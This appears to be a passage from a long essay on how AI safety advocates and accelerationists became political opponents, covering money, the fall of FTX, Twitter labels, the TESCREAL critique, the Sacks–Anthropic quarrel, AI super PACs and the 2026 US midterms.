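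People who want AI regulation can't entirely disown the result. Transformer pointed out that many of them, including Anthropic, had long argued that companies should not decide alone whether to release a dangerous model. Transformer still called the result "the worst version" of a licensing regime, because it was arbitrary and came only after people were using the model. The administration was trying to prevent hacking, not extinction, so the episode is little evidence of whether a state could enforce a ban on superintelligence. But it does show that a government may use its powers for purposes that the people who asked for them did not intend.

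An article from the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, had warned that any "regulatory choke point" would become a political tool for later administrations. This one became a political tool under the administration that created it. Each measure was easy to undo, since Biden's order lasted less than fifteen months and the export controls lasted 18 days. But the companies' new habits outlasted the export controls, and Anthropic promised early access to its models as the controls ended. An informal system may be harder to abolish than a law, because Congress has no statute to repeal and a company can't appeal when it is refused a permission it was never officially required to get. Ball had earlier told 80,000 Hours that his main worry was getting locked into some kind of bad arrangement.

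Anthropic and Conner both want Congress to replace this system with a law. Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Conner would let the president restrict a model temporarily, but officials would have to disclose what they had done, companies could go to court, and Congress might be able to overrule the decision. Thierer's allies could answer that officials who abused one power should not get another. Their objection is strongest if Congress leaves the export controls as they are, because a president who found the new process inconvenient could go back to using them.

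## Why former allies became opponents

In the 2000s Peter Thiel helped fund Yudkowsky's institute, but in 2025 he called Yudkowsky a legionnaire of the Antichrist. They disagree about how dangerous AI is and whether governments can be trusted to restrain it, but people in their circle had argued about both questions for years and stayed on speaking terms. Participants and outside critics have suggested four social reasons for the change: AI products made a theoretical question practical, money gave people opposing interests, the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX discredited one side, and Twitter rewarded the most extreme members of both sides.

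### When the argument became practical

When Hanson and Yudkowsky argued in 2008 about whether a single AI could take over the world, nobody's job or investments depended on who was right. By the spring of 2023, AI companies had a popular product, and people who feared AI were asking governments to restrain those companies. If this change turned allies into opponents, most of the hostility should have been a response to demands for restrictions rather than to warnings alone.

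Much of the history fits the idea that proposals to restrict technology provoked more opposition than worries about its risks. The Extropians debated Bostrom's worries about superintelligence fairly calmly in 1998, but Bill Joy annoyed them in 2000 by asking humanity to give the technology up. Andreessen published his first essay on AI eleven weeks after the pause letter and three weeks after Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency. But Musk and Altman had called for regulation in 2014 and 2015, and nobody started a movement against them then, probably because there was not yet much to regulate.

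The products and the demands for laws explain why the hostility grew so quickly in 2023, but they did not start it. Guillaume Verdon announced effective accelerationism in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT, when hardly anyone was campaigning for a law. He and his friends were already mocking effective altruists. Thiel, by his own account, lost patience with Yudkowsky's institute around 2015 because its members had become gloomy, and no law was involved. The products and the demands for laws also don't explain why people who saw the same products took different sides.

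### Money

If money caused the split, people's opinions should track their investments. In Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, the technology critic Molly White argues that both effective altruism and effective accelerationism tend to justify whatever makes their adherents rich. An effective altruist can take a highly paid job to give the money away, and an accelerationist can treat any rule that reduces profits as a crime against humanity. White asks where to find the former billionaires who adopted one of these philosophies and decided their wealth was indefensible. She admits that some effective altruists give away much of their income and live modestly.

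OpenAI is the best case for this explanation. In *The Singularity is Nigh!*, an essay first published by The Economist in 2023, the political scientist Henry Farrell writes that OpenAI's founders made it a non-profit so that it would not ignore the dangers of AI, but that "the incentives shifted as the funding flooded in". In 2015, Altman wanted governments to regulate AI, but in 2024, when OpenAI had large investors and paying customers, it opposed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047.

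Safety groups also faced financial pressure, because they depended on very few donors. Open Philanthropy supplied about 60% of the money that MIRI's six largest named donors had given by November 2021. A researcher who relies on such a donor has some reason not to conclude that the danger from AI is small, while an investor in AI has some incentive in the other direction.

The donors had mostly made their money in the same industry as their opponents. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, summarising an academic critique of both camps, lists Musk, Thiel, Altman and Andreessen alongside Jaan Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin, Sam Bankman-Fried and Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder behind Open Philanthropy. Some backed both caution and faster development. Tallinn, for example, funded safety research and led the first investment in Anthropic.

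Warnings can be profitable as well. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) lists several ways talk of extinction helps AI companies. It makes their products seem powerful, which attracts investors and staff. It may lead to rules that small competitors can't afford, and it draws attention away from disputes over copyright and surveillance. This is a real conflict of interest, but it also weakens the financial explanation, because if the profit motive can account for both an executive's warnings and his reassurances, it can't be used to predict which he will give.

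Some people also acted against their financial interests or had little at stake. Geoffrey Hinton resigned from Google in 2023 to speak freely about the danger. Hanson, Caplan and Cowen, who opposed a ban, held university posts that did not depend on AI companies. Thiel's distrust of government predates the AI boom by decades. Money probably affected whose opinions reached the public more than it affected what people believed, since few libertarians who distrust regulators have a venture capital firm to publish their essays.

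### FTX and effective altruism's reputation

Sam Bankman-Fried was effective altruism's best-known success. As the philosopher Émile Torres writes in the Truthdig article *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, he took a job at the trading firm Jane Street after talking with William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders. He planned to earn a great deal and give it away, and later decided he could earn more by starting his own cryptocurrency businesses, the trading firm Alameda Research and the exchange FTX.

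In November 2022 FTX's customers rushed to withdraw their money, and the exchange could not pay them because Alameda had used billions of dollars of their deposits. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, nineteen days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

People worried about AI began to get newspaper coverage at a bad time, when the movement that had paid for much of their work was in disgrace. Critics could say that Bankman-Fried had followed the movement's reasoning, since someone who believes he may do a little harm to earn money for good causes might conclude that he may also steal. In his June 2023 essay, Andreessen named Bankman-Fried as a recent donor to what he called the AI-risk cult.

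Ozy Brennan replied in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* that effective altruists universally condemned the fraud. Brennan added that 80,000 Hours, the movement's careers charity, had consistently advised against harmful jobs, and that any large movement will include some people who do evil. The article appeared in Asterisk, a magazine with ties to effective altruism. It fairly answers the charge that effective altruism recommends fraud, but a movement can lose its reputation because of one member even if he broke its rules.

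The collapse of FTX did limited damage inside the effective altruism movement. Rethink Priorities' *FTX Community Response Survey Results* reported that by December 2022, effective altruists' satisfaction with their community had fallen by a small but statistically significant amount. About half said the crisis had given them concerns about the movement's leaders and central organisations. In a later survey, *Updates on community health survey results*, 46% wanted the community to change more than it already had because of FTX, while 26% disagreed, and 41% thought it lacked leadership. Trust in its main organisations was slightly lower than just after the collapse.

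Few members of the public connected FTX's collapse with effective altruism. *How has FTX’s collapse affected public perception of EA?* reports a survey in which 233 people, about a fifth of those asked, had heard of effective altruism. Only 13 of them mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried when asked what it meant or where they had heard of it. Americans who knew of the movement still viewed it favourably on the whole. But the people whose opinions mattered most to this dispute were investors, founders and programmers, many of whom had followed cryptocurrency closely. A survey of the public can't show how the collapse affected the movement's standing among them.

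Research on AI safety grew quickly despite the FTX scandal. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading AI conferences, and found that the share on AI safety rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, or from roughly 35 papers to roughly 1,300. These figures show that the subject survived the scandal, but they don't measure effective altruism's reputation, because researchers can study AI safety without any connection to the movement. Eurozine's *Dangerous dreams* makes a similar distinction when it describes an article by a writer named Ward, who thinks the fraud damaged effective altruism's reputation after the philosophy had already become established in universities and influential companies.

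Another difficulty is that Verdon's mockery and Thiel's break with MIRI both came before FTX collapsed. The collapse gave them a new argument against people they already disliked. It may have had more effect on founders and investors who had no firm opinion in 2022, but nobody seems to have asked them about it.

### Labels and Twitter

By 2023 people on Twitter were insulting anyone who expected AI to cause a catastrophe as a "doomer" and anyone who wanted to slow AI down as a "decel", short for decelerationist. Accelerationists chose their own label, "e/acc". White points out that "effective altruist" also became a synonym for someone worried about AI, although most people who want companies to develop AI responsibly have nothing to do with effective altruism.

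Labels like these can change what people are willing to think. Bristow and colleagues warn about ideological sorting, in which people's answers to separate questions come to depend on their group. Whether AI is very dangerous and whether governments can be trusted to restrict it are separate questions, with four combinations of answers, but a feud between "doomers" and accelerationists leaves room for only two. Someone like Buterin, who fears both AI and central power, has no obvious side.

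Sorting also leaves fewer of what Bristow and colleagues call "surprising validators", people who openly say that the other side is right about something. If Andreessen told his followers that the risk of extinction was worth taking seriously, they would probably listen more closely to him than to Yudkowsky. But someone who has joined a feud has good reason not to admit such things.

Farrell compares the dispute to a religious schism. In the early nineteenth century the French utopian Henri de Saint-Simon proposed a religion of scientific progress, directed by a 21-member "Council of Newton". Hayek later described how it broke up into feuding sects. Farrell thinks the AI schism likewise makes the people in it "more likely to say and perhaps believe stupid things". His example is Andreessen, who had earlier argued more carefully about engineers' humility and dealing with the problems of AI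 as they arose.

The best evidence that Twitter made people more extreme is that Verdon apparently argued much more mildly when he spoke to Forbes and later debated Buterin than he did on Twitter as "Beff Jezos".

However, some of the most inflammatory statements first appeared outside Twitter. Yudkowsky wrote about airstrikes on data centres in Time, and Andreessen called preventable deaths "a form of murder" in a long manifesto that he had plenty of time to revise. Both men seem to have meant what they wrote, though Twitter may have spread these passages and obscured their qualifications.

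The labels also misled outsiders. Prospect's *Two warring visions of artificial intelligence*, by the media scholar Ethan Zuckerman, presented Altman's dismissal in November 2023 as an apparent fight between doomers and accelerationists, a reading that later testimony did not support.

### Musk, Altman and Anthropic

Elon Musk is hard to place in either camp. In March 2023 he registered xAI, a company to build advanced AI, and signed an open letter asking all AI labs to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. That November, at the British government's summit on AI safety, he talked about the need for an "off switch" for hostile AI. Days later, xAI announced its first chatbot, Grok.

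Part of Musk's motive may have been to gain time to catch up with OpenAI, but his warnings and his gifts to safety research began long before he had an AI company to promote, and he later supported SB 1047 against xAI's interests. He also had a theory of why his own AI would be safer. In April 2023 he told the television host Tucker Carlson that an AI built to understand the universe would be unlikely to wipe out humans, because they are an interesting part of it. This resembles Yudkowsky's hope in the 1990s that a machine looking for the truth would also turn out to be good. It has the same weakness, since a machine might find people interesting and still treat them badly, as scientists sometimes treat animals.

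Altman's signature on the extinction statement is easier to reconcile with his business, because the statement did not commit him to any action. But he had given the same warning in 2015, before OpenAI existed, so he did not invent it to sell ChatGPT.

Anthropic's founders are the hardest people to place if the field is divided by how much each side fears AI. They left OpenAI partly because they thought it took the dangers too lightly, and then built some of the most powerful models in the world. Eurozine quotes Ward's complaint that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic believe safety depends, "conveniently", on their doing the work themselves. The usual defence, which Altman gave Musk in 2015, is that somebody will build powerful AI anyway. That defence works only if Anthropic does not make its rivals move faster, and competition from a strong new company would normally speed them up.

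Musk, Altman and Anthropic's founders all agree with Yudkowsky that AI could be disastrous. They disagree with him about whether anyone can stop the race to build it, and in 2001 he would have taken their side. If he still believed that the race was unstoppable and that he knew how to win it safely, he might be running an AI company himself.

None of the four social explanations predicts this difference, which suggests that people's beliefs mattered a good deal. But money may have made one belief more attractive than the other, because the founder of an AI company can keep his company if he decides that nobody can stop the race.

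### TESCREAL

Some critics deny that the two camps are really opponents. In 2023 Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping sets of ideas. They are transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism (the belief that a singularity is coming), cosmism (a vision of people merging with technology and spreading through space), rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism (the view that the effects of our actions on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics).

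Torres, a former longtermist, argues that these ideas arose one after another from the same people. All of them promise a future in which advanced technology brings abundance, immortality and trillions of "posthuman" descendants living among the stars. A superintelligence would be the quickest way to get there, unless it killed everyone first. On this account, doomers and accelerationists want the same future but disagree about how likely superintelligence is to kill everyone. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, quotes Torres's judgement that the visions of effective altruists and effective accelerationists are "more or less identical".

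Gebru and Torres also trace the bundle to the twentieth-century eugenics movement, which tried to improve the human race by controlling who had children. They see the same attitudes in the interest that the bundle's adherents take in intelligence and IQ. They think talk of utopia and extinction lets AI companies avoid responsibility for harm they are doing now, especially to minorities.

The historical part of the argument is largely right about the people in this dispute. Several of them came from the Extropians' mailing list, and Andreessen adopted the critics' term. According to Truthdig, his Twitter profile for a while read "cyberpunk activist; embracer of variance; TESCREAList".

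Brennan accepts that Yudkowsky and Andreessen both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that intelligences descended from humanity can and should spread across the stars. Brennan suggests that a medieval peasant who heard Republicans and Democrats argue would first notice that both sides believed in elections and free speech. An outsider to Silicon Valley may likewise need to hear first what the two sides share. But not everyone in the debate accepts all of these ideas, and Brennan says plenty of effective altruists worry about AI without being transhumanists.

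Torres counts anyone linked to more than one of the seven ideologies as a TESCREAList. Rationalists and effective altruists attend the same events, so this very low bar can make two people seem to share a worldview when they only have some friends in common. "More or less identical" also overstates the similarity, since Verdon and bayeslord would accept machine successors that Yudkowsky fears might want nothing of value.

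Torres thinks longtermism explains Yudkowsky's willingness to risk nuclear war. When asked how many people could die to prevent AGI, Yudkowsky answered that enough should survive to rebuild, because then "there's still a chance of reaching the stars someday". The remark shows that he cares about the distant future, but someone who expects AI to kill all 8 billion people alive today could want a ban without considering future generations.

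A more basic limitation of the label is that a belief both camps share can explain why they talk to each other so much, but not why they disagree. Torres's own position illustrates this. Brennan reports that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, which puts Torres close to Yudkowsky on policy and far from him on nearly everything else.

### Studies of what each side wrote

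Most writing about the split relies on a few striking quotations, but Pérez-Urbina (2025) tried to be more systematic in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*. He defined an "AI executive elite" of 19 people, mainly the heads of leading AI companies and partners at large venture capital firms that had invested in them. He chose 14 texts from 32 of their essays, articles and book chapters, taking two from each of the seven people who had written most on the subject: Altman, Amodei, Andreessen, Vinod Khosla, Sundar Pichai, Mustafa Suleyman and Hemant Taneja.

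He then labelled individual sentences. Some labels marked excessive faith in technology, such as the promise of a utopia or the claim that technology drives all progress. Others marked ways of answering a concern, such as dismissing it or proposing a law. He gave the most important labels double weight and adjusted for length, which produced two totals for each text: P for statements that support or protect this faith, and A for statements against it. From these he calculated

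adherence = P − A

balance = min(P, A) ÷ (P + A)

A text with P = 10 and A = 5 has an adherence of 5 and a balance of 0.33. Balance can't exceed 0.5, and it is zero if every labelled statement points the same way.

The typical text was moderately favourable to technology, but both of Andreessen's were extreme and one-sided. He acknowledged no concerns in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which contained more dismissals than any other text. Amodei's 2023 remarks on Anthropic's safety policy were at the opposite extreme. Altman published two articles within a few months in 2024, the first moderately favourable and the second among the most favourable of all. In every text except the manifesto, the author acknowledged some risk and then justified it, played it down or offered a technical solution.

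The scores measure an argument's tone better than its quality. Refuting a concern with evidence raises P, and proposing a technical remedy raises it as much as dismissing the concern outright. A researcher who wanted to solve alignment with better mathematics would therefore seem to have too much faith in technology.

Pérez-Urbina also concludes that the elite became more polarised after ChatGPT. Five of the seven authors were more favourable in their later text, but only Khosla and Pichai have one text from before ChatGPT and one from after. Four of the five texts most dismissive of concerns came from the later period, but so did ten of all fourteen texts, so a random choice of five would have included three or four from that period. He also treats the fact that 18 of the 19 executives did not sign the pause letter as a sign that they rejected its concern for safety. This is weak evidence,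 since Yudkowsky didn't sign it either. Musk, the only executive who did sign, is missing from the results because he had published no essay that met the study's criteria.

*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares one text each from MIRI, Andreessen and DAIR. It finds that all three treat the future of AI as nearly fixed unless people adopt the author's remedy: a global halt for MIRI, free markets for Andreessen, and community control for DAIR. This finding is useful as an observation about style, but almost every political campaign warns of a bad future that its own programme would prevent. Three documents also can't represent three movements, and Hanson, Buterin and Ball would not fit any of the three.

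Bristow and colleagues object to sorting people into camps at all. They mainly discuss a different dispute, between researchers who study present harms such as discrimination and researchers who fear uncontrollable AI. They argue that these two groups overlap, have internal disagreements and support many of the same policies. They also list accelerationists, supporters of d/acc, libertarians, investors and open-source developers, and know of no complete map of all these groups. They withheld some references and the names of people who commented on their drafts because the subject was so sensitive.

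Their argument applies just as well to the libertarians, who disagree about the size of the danger, the speed of progress, the competence of governments and the value of machine successors. A person's answer on one question does not determine the others. But a better map of these views may help less than their argument suggests, because people with many different views still have to support or oppose a bill once a legislature votes on it.

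### The missing study

All these researchers examined published texts, which can't show why someone changed sides. No published study seems to have followed the same people from before the quarrel became public until after it. Such a study could use the archives of the Extropians list and LessWrong, which record what many of these people thought at the time. Charities and companies have also disclosed some of their donations and investments. Silva cites a 2026 study by Roytburg and Miller of who writes papers with whom in AI safety and AI ethics. Researchers could study the ties among the investors, founders and writers in this dispute in a similar way, and interview them as well.

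Such a study could test these explanations. If money was the main cause, people's views should have changed after they invested in an AI company or took a safety group's grant. If the main cause was FTX's collapse, the break should have come in November 2022 and been sharpest among people who had trusted Bankman-Fried. If it was Twitter, the heaviest users should have become more extreme than their friends who rarely posted. If it was the arrival of AI products and proposals to restrict them, people might have barely changed their estimates of the danger but come to think much worse of anyone who disagreed.

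## Money and party politics after 2023

In July 2024 Marc Andreessen and his business partner, Ben Horowitz, announced on their podcast that they would support Donald Trump for president. Andreessen had backed Hillary Clinton in 2016, like most technology founders. Over the next two years, the argument over AI risk, which had begun among acquaintances, became part of American party politics, and both camps raised money to elect allies to Congress.

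### Why Andreessen chose Trump

Andreessen and Horowitz said they wanted the better candidate for start-ups, which they called "Little Tech". Their reasons had little to do with human extinction. They complained that President Biden's regulators had sued cryptocurrency companies, and that his 2023 order on AI would lead to rules only large companies could afford. Biden had also proposed a minimum tax of 25% on the income of households worth over $100 million, including gains on shares they had not sold. A founder whose shares rose by $200 million in a year could owe $50 million without having sold any. Andreessen described this tax as the final straw.

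After the election he made a more serious charge, that Biden's officials had told him and Horowitz in the spring of 2024 not to bother funding AI start-ups because the government would let only a few large companies build advanced AI. If true, this is better evidence for his theory of regulatory capture than anything in his 2023 essays, but it rests on his account of private meetings.

Elon Musk endorsed Trump the same month and spent more than $250 million on the election. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had worked with Peter Thiel at PayPal, had already held a fundraiser for Trump in San Francisco. Thiel gave nothing that year, but he had once employed Trump's running mate, JD Vance, and had spent $15 million supporting Vance's Senate campaign. People now call these investors and founders the tech right. Other well-known investors, such as Reid Hoffman and Vinod Khosla, supported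 Kamala Harris, and in October Horowitz said he would donate to her side too.

Trump's platform only partly matched libertarian views. He promised lighter rules for AI and cryptocurrency, but also high tariffs and mass deportations, which require a large and active state.

Effective accelerationism lost its distinct identity within this alliance. As The New Atlantis had noted, its members knew what they opposed better than what they wanted, and the Republican platform of 2024 opposed many of the same things, including Biden's order. Politicians had no use for the movement's ideas about thermodynamics. One observer thought safety advocates had helped turn anonymous Twitter users into an organised political force by proposing limits on open-source AI, because a movement forms more easily when it has an enemy. Some accelerationists adapted the "come and take it" flag to refer to their GPUs.

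### David Sacks and Anthropic

In December 2024 Trump chose Sacks to advise him on AI and cryptocurrency. Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at Andreessen's firm, joined Sacks in the White House. In his October 2025 essay *The Devil You Know*, the policy writer Anton Leicht judged that they and a few colleagues at the Commerce Department had gained control of most important AI decisions. They resisted tighter limits on selling chips to China, supported American data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and wrote the administration's AI Action Plan.

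The plan was more moderate than Andreessen's manifesto. It recommended research on how AI models work and how to control them, and Leicht thought it delivered something on safety. But Sacks had no patience with people who feared superintelligence. In August 2025 he wrote that the "doomer narratives" had been wrong, because several companies had models of similar ability and none was pulling far ahead. Hanson had used a similar argument against Yudkowsky in 2008.

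Sacks's best-known quarrel began that October, when Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published an essay, "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear". *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (Lee, 2025) quotes him as saying he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was going. According to 404 Media, he compared AI to "a real and mysterious creature" that people would have to understand before taming it. He wanted AI companies to be open about what they were building and to listen to people's worries.

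Sacks answered on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Clark found the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). Hoffman, another PayPal veteran, defended Anthropic. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the accusation and stressed how much he agreed with Vance (Nolan 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

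Sacks was applying Andreessen's theory of Baptists and bootleggers to Anthropic, and it fits poorly. California had just passed SB 53 with Anthropic's support, but that law mostly exempts start-ups and regulates Anthropic much as it does OpenAI and Google. Sacks could have made a better argument about open models. Anthropic does not publish its models for anyone to download, so it would gain from stricter rules that made its competitors afraid to publish theirs.

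Sacks's choice to attack safety advocates is odd, since they like technology more than most of his opponents do. Leicht argues that Sacks could attack effective altruists without offending anyone he needed, because there were none among Republican lawmakers. If he had been as scornful of people worried about jobs or children, he would have started a fight with powerful Republican senators.

### The safety camp's new allies

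Those senators were already working with people who feared AI. In 2025, Congress considered blocking state AI laws for ten years. Very few of the opponents were worried about superintelligence. They included the House Freedom Caucus, the Heritage Foundation's advocacy arm, dozens of Republican governors and state attorneys general, and more than 140 civil society groups, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*.

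Each ally wanted something different. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee wanted to protect children online and stop companies from copying musicians' voices. Governors wanted to keep their states' powers. Senator Josh Hawley feared for workers' jobs. In September 2025 he called transhumanism incompatible with American ideals at a conference of national conservatives, who put nation, religion and family ahead of free markets. Steve Bannon distrusted the technology billionaires around Trump. In October he signed a Future of Life Institute statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public wanted it and scientists broadly agreed it would be safe.

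On the left, unions and many Democrats thought the main problem was who controls AI. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to the politics of AI, calls them AI populists and separates them from the safety camp, which fears the technology itself. The populists wanted to reduce the industry's influence over politicians, and Democratic candidates campaigned on jobs and electricity bills.

Yudkowsky and his new allies agree on very little except that someone should stop the AI companies. He still hopes that people will one day reach the stars, and he wants to make them more intelligent first. Hawley objects to that kind of ambition. Leicht warned safety advocates that populists had adopted their proposals when doing so was popular and had no downside, and might drop them once they had to govern.

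### An attempt at a truce

Some people on both sides wanted to stop fighting. At The Curve, an AI conference in autumn 2025, many private conversations were about a "grand bargain", according to Second Thoughts' *A Coalition For The Future*. Safety advocates would get federal rules for the most advanced models, and accelerationists would get preemption, meaning federal law would override the state laws they disliked.

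Dean Ball, who had recently left the White House, drafted a bill. Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted* gives its main terms:

- Companies that spend heavily on AI research would have to publish how they test for catastrophic risks and reduce them.
- Developers of widely used models would have to publish a specification of how they want each model to behave, including any changes for children.
- For three years, states could not pass laws aimed at AI developers on pricing, discrimination, disclosure or mental health.
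- Courts would continue to apply ordinary law to AI, including liability for harm.

The first rule applied based on a company's spending so that it would cover companies such as Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever founded after leaving OpenAI and which plans to sell nothing until it has built a superintelligence. The ban on state laws would expire after three years, while the disclosure rules would be permanent. But California already required much of the first disclosure, so safety advocates would mainly have gained a national version of California's law, and people who wanted to stop AI, as Yudkowsky did, would have gained almost nothing.

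Leicht supported the bargain in *A Preemption Deal Worth Making* because he thought both camps were about to lose influence to people who understood AI less well. In the second essay, he argued that the tech right was weaker than it looked. Christian conservatives brought the party millions of voters in important states, while the tech right brought expertise, money and business connections, which were enough to win decisions that few voters noticed. He expected that once voters cared about AI, Republican politicians would have to choose between those voters and a small group of investors.

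He asked safety advocates to put up with insults and the tech right to stop hunting for effective altruists. Both had reason to refuse. The tech right held power in the White House and saw no need to share it, while many safety advocates expected it to lose that power soon. That November, Republican leaders tried again to block state laws without such a deal, and failed. In April 2026, Leicht complained in *Failing the Future* of the accelerationists' "regulatory nihilism" and predicted that they would have no allies left by 2028. The same month, Sam Altman's house was attacked with a Molotov cocktail, which led Yudkowsky to write against private violence.

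Two versions of a compromise appeared in June 2026. The draft from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan resembled Ball's. LawAI called it a true compromise, "which means that everyone hates it". The White House preferred the other version and, according to Axios, was negotiating with Blackburn to exchange preemption for laws on children's safety, age checks and the copying of people's voices and faces. AI safety advocates had no obvious part in that deal. Jung (2026), of the free-market group TechFreedom, concluded in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that overriding state AI laws would require votes from both parties.

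Leicht wrote in a footnote that a security scare might put the defence agencies in charge of AI policy, and added that "you can't plan for that". Something close to this happened when Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 and the government began to restrict new models.

### Leading the Future and Public First

Both camps also created super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. The first large one, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 and planned to support politicians of both parties who shared Sacks's view of regulation, according to Fortune (2025). The group wanted light rules and a single national law.

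Almost all its early money came from four people. Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), its first filing with the Federal Election Commission (FEC), shows income of $50.3 million by the end of 2025. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026), which uses the same official records, brings the figures up to March:

| Donor | By 31 December 2025 | By 31 March 2026 |
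|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen | $12.5 million | $25 million |
| Ben Horowitz | $12.5 million | $25 million |
| Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI | $12.5 million | $12.5 million |
| Anna Brockman, his wife | $12.5 million | $12.5 million |
| Perplexity, an AI search company | $100,000 | $100,000 |

The group said in April that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million (Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026)). It passed money to two affiliates, Think Big, for Democrats, and American Mission, for Republicans. NOTUS also names as donors Joe Lonsdale, who had defended Thiel's Antichrist lectures, and the investor Ron Conway. Conway owned shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Transformer's *AI embraces crypto's dirty politics*.

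The rival network, Public First, wanted stricter rules. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports from FEC records that Dario Amodei gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic gave $40 million to a related non-profit, according to Gage, though Sledge reports that Anthropic barred the non-profit from spending the money on elections. Such a condition has limited effect, because a group given money for one purpose can spend more of its other money on elections.

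Leading the Future copied Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. In 2024 Fairshake spent enough against a few critics to frighten many other politicians into leaving the industry alone. Leicht doubted that this would work for AI. Few voters cared about cryptocurrency, so politicians lost nothing by giving in to the industry. AI raised concerns about jobs, children and electricity bills, which voters did care about, and a candidate could gain support by complaining that AI billionaires were trying to defeat him.

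The first big test came in June 2026, in the Democratic primary for a congressional seat in New York City. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written New York's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Bores came second, but Leading the Future did not gain an ally, because the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

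After that the AI groups became cautious. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. A researcher at the consumer group Public Citizen told him that the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". The same month Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### The elections of November 2026

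The Democrats won both houses of Congress in the 2026 midterms. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) reports 256 Democrats to 169 Republicans in the House and 55 to 44 in the Senate, with some seats still undecided.

Groups on the side of stricter rules had outspent the industry. Gage's totals from FEC data are $44.4 million for the safety and populist groups and $27.9 million for Leading the Future and its affiliates. She also lists how their candidates did in the main races:

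| Group | Main donors | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans | Lost with three Republicans, won with one Democrat, and won in safe seats |
| Public First | Anthropic's leaders and staff | Won with four Democrats, lost with four of five Republicans |
| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | AI workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors | All ten of the candidates they opposed lost |

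Leading the Future spent more to support Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina, than it spent on any other general-election candidate. The total was $3.2 million according to official records and $4.8 million according to press reports. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline." The winning candidates backed by Public First included Scott Wiener, who wrote California's two AI safety bills and was elected to Congress.

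Party affiliation explains nearly all of these results, even though they look like a triumph for the safety camp. Of the thirteen candidates supported by the two main networks in Gage's list, all five Democrats won and seven of the eight Republicans lost. In one Florida district the networks backed opposite sides, and Leading the Future won because it had chosen the Democrat. Party also largely explains the populists' perfect record, since nine of their ten targets were Republicans and the party had a terrible year.

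The cryptocurrency industry also did badly in the 2026 midterms. White (2026) found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say they didn't* that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Sherrod Brown of Ohio won his Senate race even though the industry spent $64 million to defeat him. Leicht had expected Fairshake's method to fail for AI because voters cared about AI, but in 2026 it also failed for cryptocurrency, which most voters ignored.

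Commentators disagree about how much AI influenced the vote. In an NBC exit poll cited by Gage, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor, and The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democrats' victory partly to voters' anxiety about technology. But Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks AI decided few votes outside some local contests. The poll is compatible with Hashim's view, because voters can care about an issue and still choose the party they would have voted for anyway.

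The local contests were clearer, with voters siding against data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Hashim quotes a Goldman Sachs warning that temporary bans could affect about 45% of planned growth in American data-centre capacity. People worried about their electricity bills may therefore slow AI more than the pause letter did, although companies can build elsewhere.

Hashim expects the new Congress to pass a stronger law than Obernolte and Trahan proposed, with compulsory testing and official approval for the most powerful models and less preemption of state laws. With 55 Senate seats, the Democrats would need five Republican votes to reach the 60 that most bills require, and then Trump's signature. Such a law would give the tech right a much worse bargain than the one Ball offered in 2025. WilmerHale expects hearings and subpoenas, including over AI companies' gifts to Trump's new White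 House ballroom. Leading the Future still has more than $20 million and says it is preparing for 2028.

### How libertarian are the two camps now?

The tech right still opposes most rules for AI companies, but it joined an administration that freely intervenes in business. In August 2025 the government bought about a tenth of the chip maker Intel and agreed to let Nvidia sell certain chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue. In 2026 it restricted models from Anthropic and OpenAI without publishing a standard. Andreessen's manifesto had praised free markets, and a consistent follower of Hayek would object to all of these measures. Some members of the tech right may dislike them but tolerate them in exchange for influence.

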